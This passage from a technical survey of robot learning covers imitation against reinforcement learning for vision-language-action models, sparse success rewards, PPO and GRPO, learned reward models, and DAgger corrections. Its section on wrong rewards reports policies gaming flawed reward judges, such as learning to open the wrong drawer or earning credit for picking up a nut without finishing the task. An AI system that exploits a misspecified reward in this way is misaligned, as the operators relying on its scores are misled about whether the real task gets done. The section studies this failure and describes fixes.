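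Newer models cope better with changed conditions. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model that succeeded in 96.75 per cent of standard LIBERO rollouts still reached 80 per cent on LIBERO-Plus without further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that also predicts future observations. After fine-tuning on the official demonstrations, it reached 87.8 per cent, and 96.2 per cent when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose. It remains weaker when the viewpoint changes or the scene is heavily rearranged.

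### Skills the robot has but can't start

Demonstrations usually begin from a standard position, but a working robot begins its next task wherever the previous one ended. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well robots carry out a new instruction received during or just after another task. It used three vision-language-action models that almost always completed LIBERO's goal tasks from the standard start, and ran 5,112 trials per model, covering 71 pairs of tasks with different objects. After the switch, π0.5 completed the new task in 26 per cent of trials, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 in 10 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT in 3 per cent.

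Wang and colleagues call a state a *task island* if the policy can do the new task from its usual start but not from that state. To check that the skill was intact, they moved OpenVLA-OFT's simulated gripper directly to a pose from the new task's demonstrations. Success rose to 95 per cent when the switch came early in the first task, but reached only 49 per cent when it came after the first task had finished, partly because that task could change the scene. The policy tolerated position errors of up to 30 millimetres and tilts of about 20 degrees, but a twist of less than 9 degrees in one direction lowered success by 20 percentage points.

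Swapping the instruction also changed the predicted motion 10 to 100 times less just before the gripper touched the first object than at the start of the approach. The robot often stalled or kept moving towards the first object.

Wang and colleagues' remedy does not change the network's weights. The software picks a pose from the new task's demonstrations and calculates which change to the network's internal features would move the predicted actions towards that pose. It applies this change at every decision until the gripper reaches the pose, then lets the policy continue unaided. Success rates rose to between 48 and 65 per cent across the three models. On a real arm, with a policy trained on 30 demonstrations per task, the success rate for task switches just before a grasp rose from 14 to 94 per cent, with five trials for each pair of tasks.

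The missing data are the movements between tasks. Ten tasks have 90 ordered pairs, and the robot can switch at many points within each pair, so recording every transition by hand would be tedious. But developers can generate transitions and train on them. Wang and colleagues cite another method, ReSteer, that does this. Task islands are therefore evidence of poor data coverage, which can be fixed in several ways besides online learning.

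### Trial and error against more demonstrations

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and reinforcement learning on the same model and task. A simulated arm controlled by OpenVLA had to put an object on a plate. Training used 16 objects and 16 tables, with varied positions. The demonstrations came from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. The reinforcement learning version started from a model trained on 140 demonstrations and was trained further by trial and error, with a reward of 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

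The imitation policy stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, although the team used up to 64,000. The next table compares it with the reinforcement learning policy. The last two columns divide each result by the same policy's success on familiar cases.

| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, share kept | Reinforcement learning, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 78% | 94% | | |
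| New table | 72% | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| New object | 45% | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| New starting positions for object and plate | 57% | 81% | 73% | 86% |
| New starting pose for the arm | 34% | 80% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 29% | 75% | 37% | 79% |

On new tables, both policies lost about the same proportion of their success, so reinforcement learning scored higher only because it was better at the task in general. The large differences were in cases that required a different movement. During practice, the reinforcement learning policy had moved the arm through a wide range of positions and missed many grasps, so it had learned what to do in those situations. The imitation policy stayed close to the planner's paths and often did not react when the object moved.

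However, these demonstrations were unusually poor material for learning to recover, because a motion planner doesn't fumble and retry as a person might. The plateau at 16,000 shows only that more recordings of this kind stopped helping, not that demonstrations in general have a limit.

The imitation baseline was also weaker than it needed to be. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) repeated the comparison in an ICML workshop paper, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a better imitation policy than the published one, using only 2,000 demonstrations and stopping training early. It succeeded in 82 per cent of familiar cases and 62 per cent of unfamiliar ones, against 92 and 77 per cent for reinforcement learning. Imitation nearly matched reinforcement learning on unfamiliar appearances (74 against 76 per cent) but remained far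 behind on unfamiliar positions and movements (46 against 82 per cent).

Poyarkov and colleagues then combined the two methods by penalising the reinforcement learning policy for departing from the imitation policy and gradually removing the penalty during training. The combined policy reached 77 per cent on unfamiliar cases after one million simulated steps, half as many as ordinary reinforcement learning needed for the same result. Simply starting reinforcement learning from the imitation policy worked less well, reaching 69 per cent overall and only 51 per cent on unfamiliar positions and movements. Most of these comparisons rest on two training runs, and some on one, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap of more than 30 points on movement is less likely to be due to chance.

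Trial and error doesn't always broaden a policy, because it improves coverage only of the situations that come up during practice. RIPT-VLA did no better than OpenVLA-OFT when Fei and colleagues moved the camera or the arm. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), a reinforcement learning stage on LIBERO's usual scenes and instructions changed π0.5's success on swapped scenes and new tasks by less than 4 points. Changing the original training data helped more in most of those tests. A policy that already succeeds in nearly every rollout gains little from repeating them, and moving the arm can't show it the scene from a different external camera.

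### Working faster than the demonstrator

A policy trained by imitation can be slightly more accurate than the people it copies. If operators place a label a few millimetres off in random directions, a network that outputs the average of their actions will be more accurate than most of them. A policy that reproduces the spread of their actions will also reproduce these errors.

Offline reinforcement learning can go further by joining the best parts of different recordings. Suppose one operator folds a box in 20 seconds and labels it in 40, while another needs 35 and 15. Their runs take 60 and 50 seconds, but combining the first operator's folding with the second's labeling would take 35. The recordings don't show whether folding the box in 10 seconds would damage the cardboard. Replaying the recorded motion at double speed isn't a safe test, because momentum and friction have different effects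 at higher speeds and the camera images blur.

Some of the limit on performance comes from the recording equipment. Remote operators work slowly because they can't feel the forces on the gripper, the controls lag and their view is poor. The robotics company Generalist instead records people working with their hands while wearing low-cost devices. Its April 2026 announcement, *GEN-1*, describes a robot that folds a box in 12 seconds. π0 and Generalist's previous model took about 34 seconds to fold identical boxes.

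Generalist says the model can work faster than the demonstrations of the task. The company credits fast human movements in the training data, a new way of running the model, and reinforcement learning from experience, but doesn't measure how much each contributed. Amin and colleagues' method also learns from the robot's own attempts, and Kadam and Parsa report that it more than doubled output per hour on the hardest tasks. Better recordings can raise a robot's top speed to that of a skilled person's hands, but to go faster, the robot usually has to try faster movements and find out which ones work.

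### The case for more and better data

The strongest argument against online learning is that today's datasets are simply too small and too narrow. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports results from 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. After fine-tuning on a new task, the model's error in predicting the next action followed a power law,

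L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data and D꜀ and α are constants fitted to each task. The practical meaning depends on α. If α is 0.5, four times as much data halves the error, but if α is 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as much. Real robots' success rates also rose with the amount of pretraining data. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of the recordings mattered more than their volume.

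By April 2026 the dataset had passed 500,000 hours. Average success at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones rose from 19 per cent without pretraining to 64 per cent with GEN-0 and 99 per cent with GEN-1, using about one hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 also recovered from mishaps. When a washer slipped in the gripper, the robot would put it down and grasp it again, push it against a slot to turn it, or use its other hand.

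Recordings of ordinary human work contain many slips and recoveries, which may be why they help. A Chinese report on the next model, 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), says the model learned from the repetitions, mistakes and recoveries in the human recordings. After a robot had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, researchers replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

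These are a company's results on tasks it chose, and GEN-1 isn't a pure test of offline data, because its training includes reinforcement learning and human guidance. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report less impressive results in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*. They pretrained LingBot-VLA on different amounts of robot data, and its success rate on 25 tasks kept rising from 3,000 hours to 20,000, with no sign of levelling off. But on a benchmark of 100 tasks, with 130 demonstrations of each task for fine-tuning, the full model succeeded in only 17 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 13 per cent for π0.5. The upward trend is a good reason to collect more data, but it is a poor guide to where success will level off.

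A better starting model can replace some demonstrations. *ScaleVLA* (2026) reports that with five demonstrations per task, enlarging the pretrained vision-language model from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters raised success on LIBERO's goal tasks from 39 to 77 per cent. The advantage generally shrank with more demonstrations. Human video can also help, depending on how developers turn it into training labels. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), 5,000 hours of video raised a robot's success on three tasks from 55 to 85 per cent with one labelling method. With another, success rose to 75 per cent at 3,000 hours and then fell back to 55.

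Targeted variety in the training data can be very effective. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Success with a moved camera rose from 56 to 93 per cent, and the average over all the changes rose from 68 to 80 per cent. The test scenes had the same kinds of alteration as the training scenes, so these gains show the value of anticipating a change. Success with unfamiliar arm poses rose only from 22 to 30 per cent. The much higher figure for ΔWAM shows that this weakness was specific to one model and its training, and that later offline methods overcame it.

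*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that better imitation can make online data unnecessary. Kripner and Straka fine-tuned π0.5 to move a chess king between two named squares and tested each policy in 1,000 simulated trials. The demonstrations came from a scripted expert that made random errors and retried missed grasps, so they included recoveries. Success rose from 10 per cent with 100 demonstrations to 60 per cent with 10,000, and to 64 per cent with longer training.

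They then added 10,000 of the policy's own rollouts to the 10,000 demonstrations. Neither copying the successful rollouts nor labelling actions as good or bad measurably improved on demonstrations alone. They also found no consistent gain from about 1,000 rollouts with automatic corrections, or from a small additional network trained by reinforcement learning. The expert succeeded 93 per cent of the time, so its success rate wasn't what limited the policy. In most failures after a grasp, a king toppled.

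The study covers one task with one training run per setting, and the corrections came from a script instead of a person. Still, reducing the learning rate to zero over the last tenth of training raised success from 29 to 60 per cent with the same data. With 100 demonstrations, choosing the policy with the lowest validation loss would have picked one that never succeeded. These results expose a weakness in many comparisons, because a team that neglects such details may credit online learning with gains that better offline training would have produced. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew similar lessons from a competition with a fixed budget of demonstrations. Careful selection of data and checkpoints mattered, and errors in predicting recorded actions were a poor guide to success on the robot.

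### Changes that old recordings can't settle

Developers can prepare a policy for changes they foresee by varying the lighting, furniture and packaging during data collection, as Fei and colleagues varied the camera.

A worn gripper is a harder case because the images may look normal while the carton slips. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs use only the current observation and keep no memory. If the images and joint positions are the same as before, such a policy will choose from the same range of grips, including the one that just failed. Demonstrations with worn grippers would teach it a firmer grip, but that grip might crush a carton when the rubber is new. To choose correctly, the policy needs some sign of wear, such as a force reading or a record of recent slips.

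Demonstrations recorded for other customers, however many there are, can't show which side of the box a new customer wants the label on, so someone has to tell the robot after deployment. A changed instruction is enough if the policy can already put the label on either side; otherwise, a few new demonstrations may be enough. Neither requires the robot to learn from its own rollouts, and a company could handle every change by recording new demonstrations and retraining. But until someone notices the change and retrains the policy, every robot in the factory will keep putting the label on the wrong side.

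## Why success and failure signals teach slowly

A robot that could detect that it had put a label on the wrong side of a box could start correcting the mistake before anyone noticed. But a deployed robot usually gets only a sparse reward, at most one success label per run. A simulator can read the positions of objects and grade every run automatically. For real robots, according to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), developers have relied on people to label runs by hand, or on hand-written reward rules that take much trial and error and break easily.

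### One label for 9,000 actions

Suppose the box job takes three minutes, which is 9,000 actions, or 360 chunks of 25. After 40 seconds, the robot creases a flap slightly crooked. Two minutes later, the lid won't close, and the robot presses on it correctly until time runs out. The label "failure" applies equally to the crooked crease and the correct pressing. Working out which actions caused the result is the *credit-assignment problem*.

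With enough rollouts, statistical analysis can identify which decisions affect success. Suppose the robot presses the flap near the hinge in half of its rollouts and near the edge in the other half, and these succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires about 190 rollouts, or nine and a half hours. If the success rates are 51 and 49 per cent, it requires almost 20,000 rollouts. The same rollouts provide evidence about all 360 decisions, but most single decisions in a long task have small effects, so detecting them takes many rollouts.

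A success label carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. For a policy that already succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the average is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

because 19 labels in 20 only confirm the obvious guess. A hundred rollouts, or five hours of work, then yield 29 bits. By comparison, a single demonstrated action in RT-2's format consists of seven numbers with 256 possible values each, which is up to 56 bits. The real figure is much lower, since each action is largely predictable from the one before, but a demonstration contains thousands of them.

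### From a label to a change in the policy

*Policy gradient* methods use rollouts and their returns to adjust the network in the direction that raises the average return. The probability of a rollout τ depends on the policy's choices and on how the world responds to them. Only the choices depend on the network's parameters θ, so the gradient of the average return J is

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ)]

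where R(τ) is the return of the whole rollout. The sum is the same gradient that behaviour cloning uses, applied to the robot's own actions. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, each update amounts to behaviour cloning on the successful rollouts. It makes all 9,000 actions in a success more likely, including any clumsy ones. Over many rollouts, the clumsy actions turn up more often in failures and lose ground, but a single update is mostly noise.

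Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces this noise without changing the average direction of the policy update. If the policy succeeds half the time, a baseline of 0.5 turns a success into +0.5 and a failure into −0.5, so failures also change the policy. The value function is a better baseline because it varies with the situation. Subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage, Âₜ.

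*Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, adds a limit on how far each update can move the policy. It compares the new probability of an action with its probability when the robot collected the data,

ρₜ = π(aₜ | oₜ; θ) / π(aₜ | oₜ; θ_old)

and maximises the average of

min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)

With ε = 0.2, if an action had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 no longer increases the objective. If its advantage is negative, lowering its probability below 0.08 no longer increases the objective. Without these limits, one lucky rollout could change the policy drastically, because the advantage is a noisy estimate.

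PPO usually computes the advantage from step-by-step changes in the value function:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The constants γ and λ lie between 0 and 1 and give less weight to later steps. When the only reward comes at the end and γ is close to 1, δ is roughly the change in the predicted chance of success. If that prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when the flap creases crooked, the crease gets −0.4 and the later pressing gets roughly zero. This solves the credit-assignment problem only if the value function is accurate, and the value function has to learn from the same labels. It can predict failure from a bad crease only after enough bad creases have ended in failure. RECAP also depends on a learned value function.

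The choice of discount factor γ causes a further problem on long tasks. If γ = 0.99 is applied at each of 9,000 actions, a success at the end is worth practically nothing at the start. If it is applied once per chunk over 360 chunks instead, the success keeps about 3 per cent of its value.

These noisy updates can damage a large model. In *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied PPO to a policy with a 3-billion-parameter backbone, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Performance fell in four of five simulated tasks. In a comparison that also replayed the original demonstrations, success at opening a new kind of window dropped from 32 to 4 per cent. Guo and colleagues think noisy gradients harmed the features learned in pretraining. They then froze the backbone and trained only the small action head during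 reinforcement learning. Afterwards, they trained the whole model to imitate its successful runs and the demonstrations. Success at the window task rose to 80 per cent.

### When every attempt in a group ends the same way

*Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, does without a value function. The robot makes several attempts from the same starting situation, and the method compares each return with the average of the group:

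Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every action in rollout i gets the same advantage, so GRPO does not locate the crooked crease within a rollout. *Agentic-VLA* (Jin and Zhang, 2026) used groups of eight. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its actions each get an advantage of +2.65, and actions in the seven failures each get −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are +1 for actions in the successes and −1 for those in the failures.

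If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every return equals the average and every advantage is zero. The table shows how often this happens and the average robot time needed to get one group with mixed results, at three minutes per attempt.

| Success rate | Information per label | Groups that all fail | Groups that all succeed | Robot time per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% | about 0% | 5.2 hours |
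| 5% | 0.29 bits | 66% | about 0% | 1.2 hours |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.4% | 0.4% | 24 minutes |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | about 0% | 66% | 1.2 hours |
| 98% | 0.14 bits | about 0% | 85% | 2.7 hours |

Learning is therefore slow when a policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. A company that wants to raise its success rate from 98 to 99.5 per cent will see slow learning even though its robots produce plenty of rollouts. Larger groups are less likely to contain no information, but each takes longer to collect. Even with 64 attempts per group, a policy with a 98 per cent success rate succeeds on every attempt in 27 per cent of groups.

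These figures assume the same success rate from every starting situation. A policy that always succeeds from half of them and always fails from the rest averages 50 per cent, but gives GRPO nothing to learn from. PPO doesn't compare attempts within a group, but it has a similar problem. Once its value function correctly predicts failure from a situation, another failure there has an advantage near zero.

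### Measuring a small improvement

The people running the robot also get little information from each trial about whether an update helped. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its measured success rate over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 95 per cent policy and 120 trials, this is about 2 points. An update that raises success to 97 per cent removes two-fifths of the failures, but 120 trials before and 120 after will usually not show the improvement. Detecting it reliably takes about 1,500 trials, or 75 hours of robot time, for each policy.

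Many real-robot comparisons use only 20 trials, so a single success changes the success rate by 5 percentage points. A team that updates the policy every day based on such comparisons can easily keep a harmful update or discard a good one.

### Scoring progress with a vision-language model

Partial credit gives more information than a success label. A score from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.3 bits, and when eight attempts all fail, it can distinguish one in which the robot reached the drawer handle from the rest. Researchers have trained vision-language models to assign such scores from video.

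Lee and colleagues first compared types of reward on three simulated tasks, using models trained to predict each type. Learned progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, while a learned success label worked much worse. To train a general model, they needed videos of failures, but public robot datasets consist mostly of successes. They therefore created failures by changing the instructions paired with existing videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure when paired with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short to show unfinished work. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

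Their larger model had an average error of 0.67 points on 2,831 robot videos with human-checked labels, the lowest of 22 models. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 model built partly for judging robot progress, had an error of 0.91. The team then used both models for reinforcement learning on a real arm and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
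|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the human labels may have beaten RoboReward partly by luck. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task is probably too large to be luck.

A reward model can also score a run while it is happening. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate progress from single frames. They labelled each training frame by how much of the demonstration's time had passed, so a frame 70 per cent of the way through got a score of 0.7. This needs no human labelling, but it counts a pause or a second attempt at a grasp as progress. Each query took about 0.36 seconds, long enough for a fast arm to take 18 actions, so the team queried the model once every ten simulated steps and reused the score in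 between.

After 768,000 steps of PPO in simulation, the progress reward raised π0.5's success from 55.6 to 58.9 per cent. The simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7, so even a perfect reward model would have added only about 5 points. Using RoboReward in the same way lowered success to 53.4 per cent, possibly because that model was built to score finished attempts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ranking is tentative.

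Jin and Zhang split the reward into smaller goals. A language model divides an instruction such as "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it" into steps, and a critic model scores progress on each. Each step's weight is one minus the policy's recent success rate on it, so steps the robot has mastered stop counting. On LIBERO's long tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning with a success label raised the success rate from 85.8 to 87.7 per cent. Using a general progress score instead raised it to 91.3 per cent, and using the weighted steps raised it to 94.6 per cent.

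### How a wrong reward misleads

Suppose an automatic judge labels 90 per cent of successes correctly but also labels 10 per cent of failures as successes. If a policy succeeds 5 per cent of the time, 100 rollouts produce about 4.5 correct success labels and 9.5 false ones. If it succeeds 98 per cent of the time, they produce about 1.8 correct failure labels and 9.8 false ones. The judge's errors therefore do the most harm when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds, which is also when labels carry the least information.

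Random reward errors mostly add noise, since successes still earn more on average. Systematic errors are worse because training reinforces whatever behavior earns the undeserved reward. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a run in which the drawer stayed shut, and described the gripper closing around a handle that it had never securely grasped. It also gave full marks while the gripper still held a toy monkey above the towel, so a policy trained on such scores would earn nothing more for letting go.

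*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) reports an extreme case in a simulated nut-assembly task. A general vision-language model judged success, and the rewards it gave rose steadily during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model had been marking runs as successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

Their remedy is to rewrite the judge's instructions before training begins. Another model proposes new wording, and the software tests it on clips from three to ten demonstrations that a person has labelled. The wording's score is the share of unfinished clips it rejects plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips it accepts. The small weight prioritises avoiding false rewards, but it also lets a judge that rejects every clip score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search from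 several starting points. *VLAW* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of counting a run as successful only if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled runs, this greatly reduced false successes.

Wording can cause errors too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) documents models that score the same run differently when someone paraphrases the instruction.

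Anyone who checks the true success rate can see these failures. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found one that this check misses. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using rewards from a model called Robometer, and then ran the policies on a real arm. The table compares Robometer's rewards with the simulator's own measure of whether the correct drawer opened.

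| Training reward | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| True task completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer, corrected | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

Success rose with Robometer's rewards, so a team watching only the success rate would have been satisfied. Robometer had also passed an accuracy check, scoring a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure was a run in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

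Training can make a robot open the wrong drawer more often, even though this scores less than success, because it scores far more than doing nothing useful. When training penalises departures from the starting policy, the ideal frequency of each outcome is its starting frequency multiplied by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that all the frequencies total 100 per cent. Suppose successes make up 17 per cent of runs and score 0.8, wrong-drawer runs make up 14 per cent and score 0.75, and the other 69 per cent do nothing useful and score 0.2. With β = 0.5, the frequencies become 34, 25 and 41 per cent.

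This rule needs only rollouts from the starting policy, so a team can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues used it to predict which of three block arrangements would cause trouble in a stacking task. Training raised wrong-block stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement but did not raise them in the other two. For the corrected reward, they redrew each simulated run with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so a robot earned nothing for opening the wrong drawer.

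A reward model's errors also matter when the robot uses it only to choose which runs to imitate. Wu and colleagues collected 60 runs of each of four real-world tasks, scored them for progress, and retrained the policy mostly on the best ones. When a general vision-language model did the scoring, the success rate fell from 46.7 to 18.3 per cent for opening a drawer but rose from 8.3 to 95 per cent for pulling a tissue from a box. Their specialised model raised the success rate on all four tasks, including to 61.7 per cent for the drawer.

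### More varied attempts

A robot learns little from even a perfect reward if its attempts are nearly identical. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO after a single demonstration and measured how similar its rollouts were. The rollouts became steadily more alike during training, while success levelled off early. *ExToken* then collected 1,024 rollouts per update and kept only the 512 most varied. Training on these worked as well as training on all 1,024, and much better than training on 512 rollouts that weren't selected for variety. The robot still had to make all 1,024 attempts, so the selection reduces computation but not robot time.

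To get variety without extra attempts, ExToken sorts the demonstrations into six groups of similar behaviour and gives each group its own token in the policy's input. In a clothes-folding task, for example, one group contained demonstrations in which the robot straightened a misaligned garment before folding it. The policy learns by imitation to associate each token with its group. During reinforcement learning, the software draws different tokens for different attempts, while a small network learns which token suits each starting scene. Once deployed, the policy gets the token this network rates highest.

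ExToken averaged 98.2 per cent on LIBERO after 100 updates of 512 rollouts each, while GRPO without the tokens averaged 96.8 per cent. The gap widened with 256 rollouts per update, where ExToken reached 93.4 per cent and GRPO 90.3 per cent. Both methods became unstable at 128.

On four real tasks, with 20 rollouts per task in each round of training and a person ready to intervene, it beat a comparable method by an average of 6.25 percentage points, or five more successes in 80 test rollouts (20 per task). The tokens also come from demonstrations, so they help the robot vary what people have already shown it but are less likely to produce a way of folding that no demonstrator used.

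Jin and Zhang vary the robot's attempts by having a vision-language model watch it and add suggestions to its instruction, such as "approach from the side". This raised success on LIBERO's long tasks from 94.6 to 96.2 per cent, only slightly better than the 95.4 per cent they got from a standard bonus for reaching unpredictable situations.

### Turning one number into a target for each action

Other work tries to get more from each advantage estimate. Like RT-2, OpenVLA turns each action into several tokens, but PPO multiplies the whole action's likelihood by a single advantage estimate. In *ROAD-VLA*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wanted a teacher that would supply a full set of target probabilities for every token. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its input, and the model without that information learns to match the teacher's outputs.

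Their first teachers received this information as text and did badly. On a simulated task of putting objects on a plate, with tables the policy hadn't practised on, PPO reached 87.2 per cent. A teacher given a description of a similar successful movement, with its numbers, led to 75.8 per cent. A teacher told where the objects lay relative to the gripper led to 4.7 per cent, and adding a written plan made no difference. In the team's training curves, policies facing changed conditions began at 27 to 31 per cent, so the last two teachers seem to have destroyed skill the model already had. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on robot actions had weakened the model's ability to use general language, and that words are too far removed from precise movements.

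Jin and Zhang's suggestions were also text, and they helped a little. They only influenced what the robot tried, and the robot still learned from the reward. By contrast, the model in ROAD-VLA's text experiments copied the teacher's probabilities whether or not the hint had improved them.

The successful version builds the teacher from the advantage instead. The software standardises the advantage of each action, limits it to between −2 and +2, and adds the result to the score of each token the model chose. If a token had a probability of 0.10, an advantage of +1 raises its target to 0.23 and an advantage of −1 lowers it to 0.04. The other 255 values share the remaining probability in their old proportions. The model then learns to match all these probabilities. To reduce noise, the method averages two advantage estimates, one from the current value function and one from a frozen older one,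 but only when both have the same sign.

This teacher reached 91.5 per cent on the unfamiliar tables. Across seven settings, average success rose from PPO's 85 per cent to 88 in familiar conditions, and from 69 to 73 in changed ones. These gains are small compared with the variation between training runs, and all the tasks involved picking up and placing objects in simulation. The targets are also less informative than their number suggests, because they show how far to move towards or away from the action the robot took, but not which of the other 255 values would have been better.

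### What each attempt costs

Simulation makes it easy to overlook how long these rollouts would take on a real robot. Jin and Zhang needed 22,400 to reach a 90 per cent success rate on LIBERO's long tasks, compared with 53,800 for an earlier method. At three minutes each, 22,400 rollouts would take 1,120 hours, or 47 days without a break. At the same pace, ExToken's "constrained" budget of 512 rollouts for each of 100 updates would take 107 days.

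Real-robot studies need far fewer attempts because the robot has less to learn. Lee and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per task, or about 86 attempts of the maximum length. They kept the diffusion policy's weights fixed and learned only which noise to feed into it, so the robot was choosing among movements it could already make.

Someone also has to reset the scene after each attempt. A simulator restores it instantly and exactly, but a box factory needs a fresh sheet of cardboard every time, and a failed run may leave a carton on the floor. If a reset takes one minute, a three-minute task allows 15 attempts an hour instead of 20. Resets are a particular problem for GRPO because it compares attempts from the same starting situation. A sheet that has been folded once has a crease, so the next attempt with it isn't quite the same task. A second policy could reset the scene, but its mistakes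 would affect the first policy's results.

The equipment also wears over a thousand hours, so the robot no longer behaves as it did in the early rollouts. A fleet can collect attempts faster, but it needs the same total robot hours, and its robots may differ from each other.

Exploration adds a risk of damage because the robot has to try actions that its policy rates as less likely to be right. If one exploratory attempt in a thousand broke something, a training run of 22,400 attempts would cause about 22 accidents. Limits on speed and force make accidents less likely, but they can also rule out the faster movements that would let a robot outperform its demonstrators. A person standing by can take over before the gripper crushes a carton, and a recording of the correction contains far more information than a failure signal.

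## Learning from human corrections during execution

When a person corrects a robot as it runs, the correction adds the right action for a situation the robot got into by itself to the training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the basic algorithm for collecting corrections.

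### DAgger and its guarantee

DAgger repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on all the data so far, which at the start are ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add the states and the expert's actions to the data, and return to step 1.

If the box-folding robot tends to press a flap down crooked, the data soon include crooked flaps and the movements that straighten them. The old data stay in the training set, so each new policy also has to fit the expert's choices in states that earlier policies reached.

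The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average imitation error of a policy π on the states that policy πᵢ reached in round i. After N rounds,

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε + regret

The left side averages each policy's error on the states it reached itself, before it had trained on labels for them. The ε on the right is the error of the single policy that best fits all N rounds of data. The regret is the extra error from not having had all those data from the start. With a *no-regret* method, the regret shrinks to zero as the rounds accumulate. Retraining on all the data has this property if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with one lowest point. At least one of the N policies must do no worse than the average, so its error on the states it reaches when it runs is at most ε plus the regret.

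Behaviour cloning limits the error only on the expert's states, so the quadratic bound had to assume the worst after a slip. DAgger limits the error on the policy's own states, and the extra cost over a task of T steps is then at most about

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acted from then on. If the expert can undo any slip within ten steps, u is at most 10 and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a slip ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. For the box robot, a crooked flap has a small u and a torn one has a large u.

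The theorem doesn't guarantee the performance of any current robot, because the loss of a deep network isn't convex in its weights and the proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T. Robot teams usually stop after two to five. The expert's actions may also be harder to imitate in the states the policy reaches than in those the expert reaches, which makes ε larger.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, in which a person supplied the correct steering for each image. Training on more of the person's laps brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to get back from the edge of the track. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of data, the policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well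 before reaching them. DAgger added those stuck positions to the training data, and the policy learned to escape them.

### From labels to takeovers

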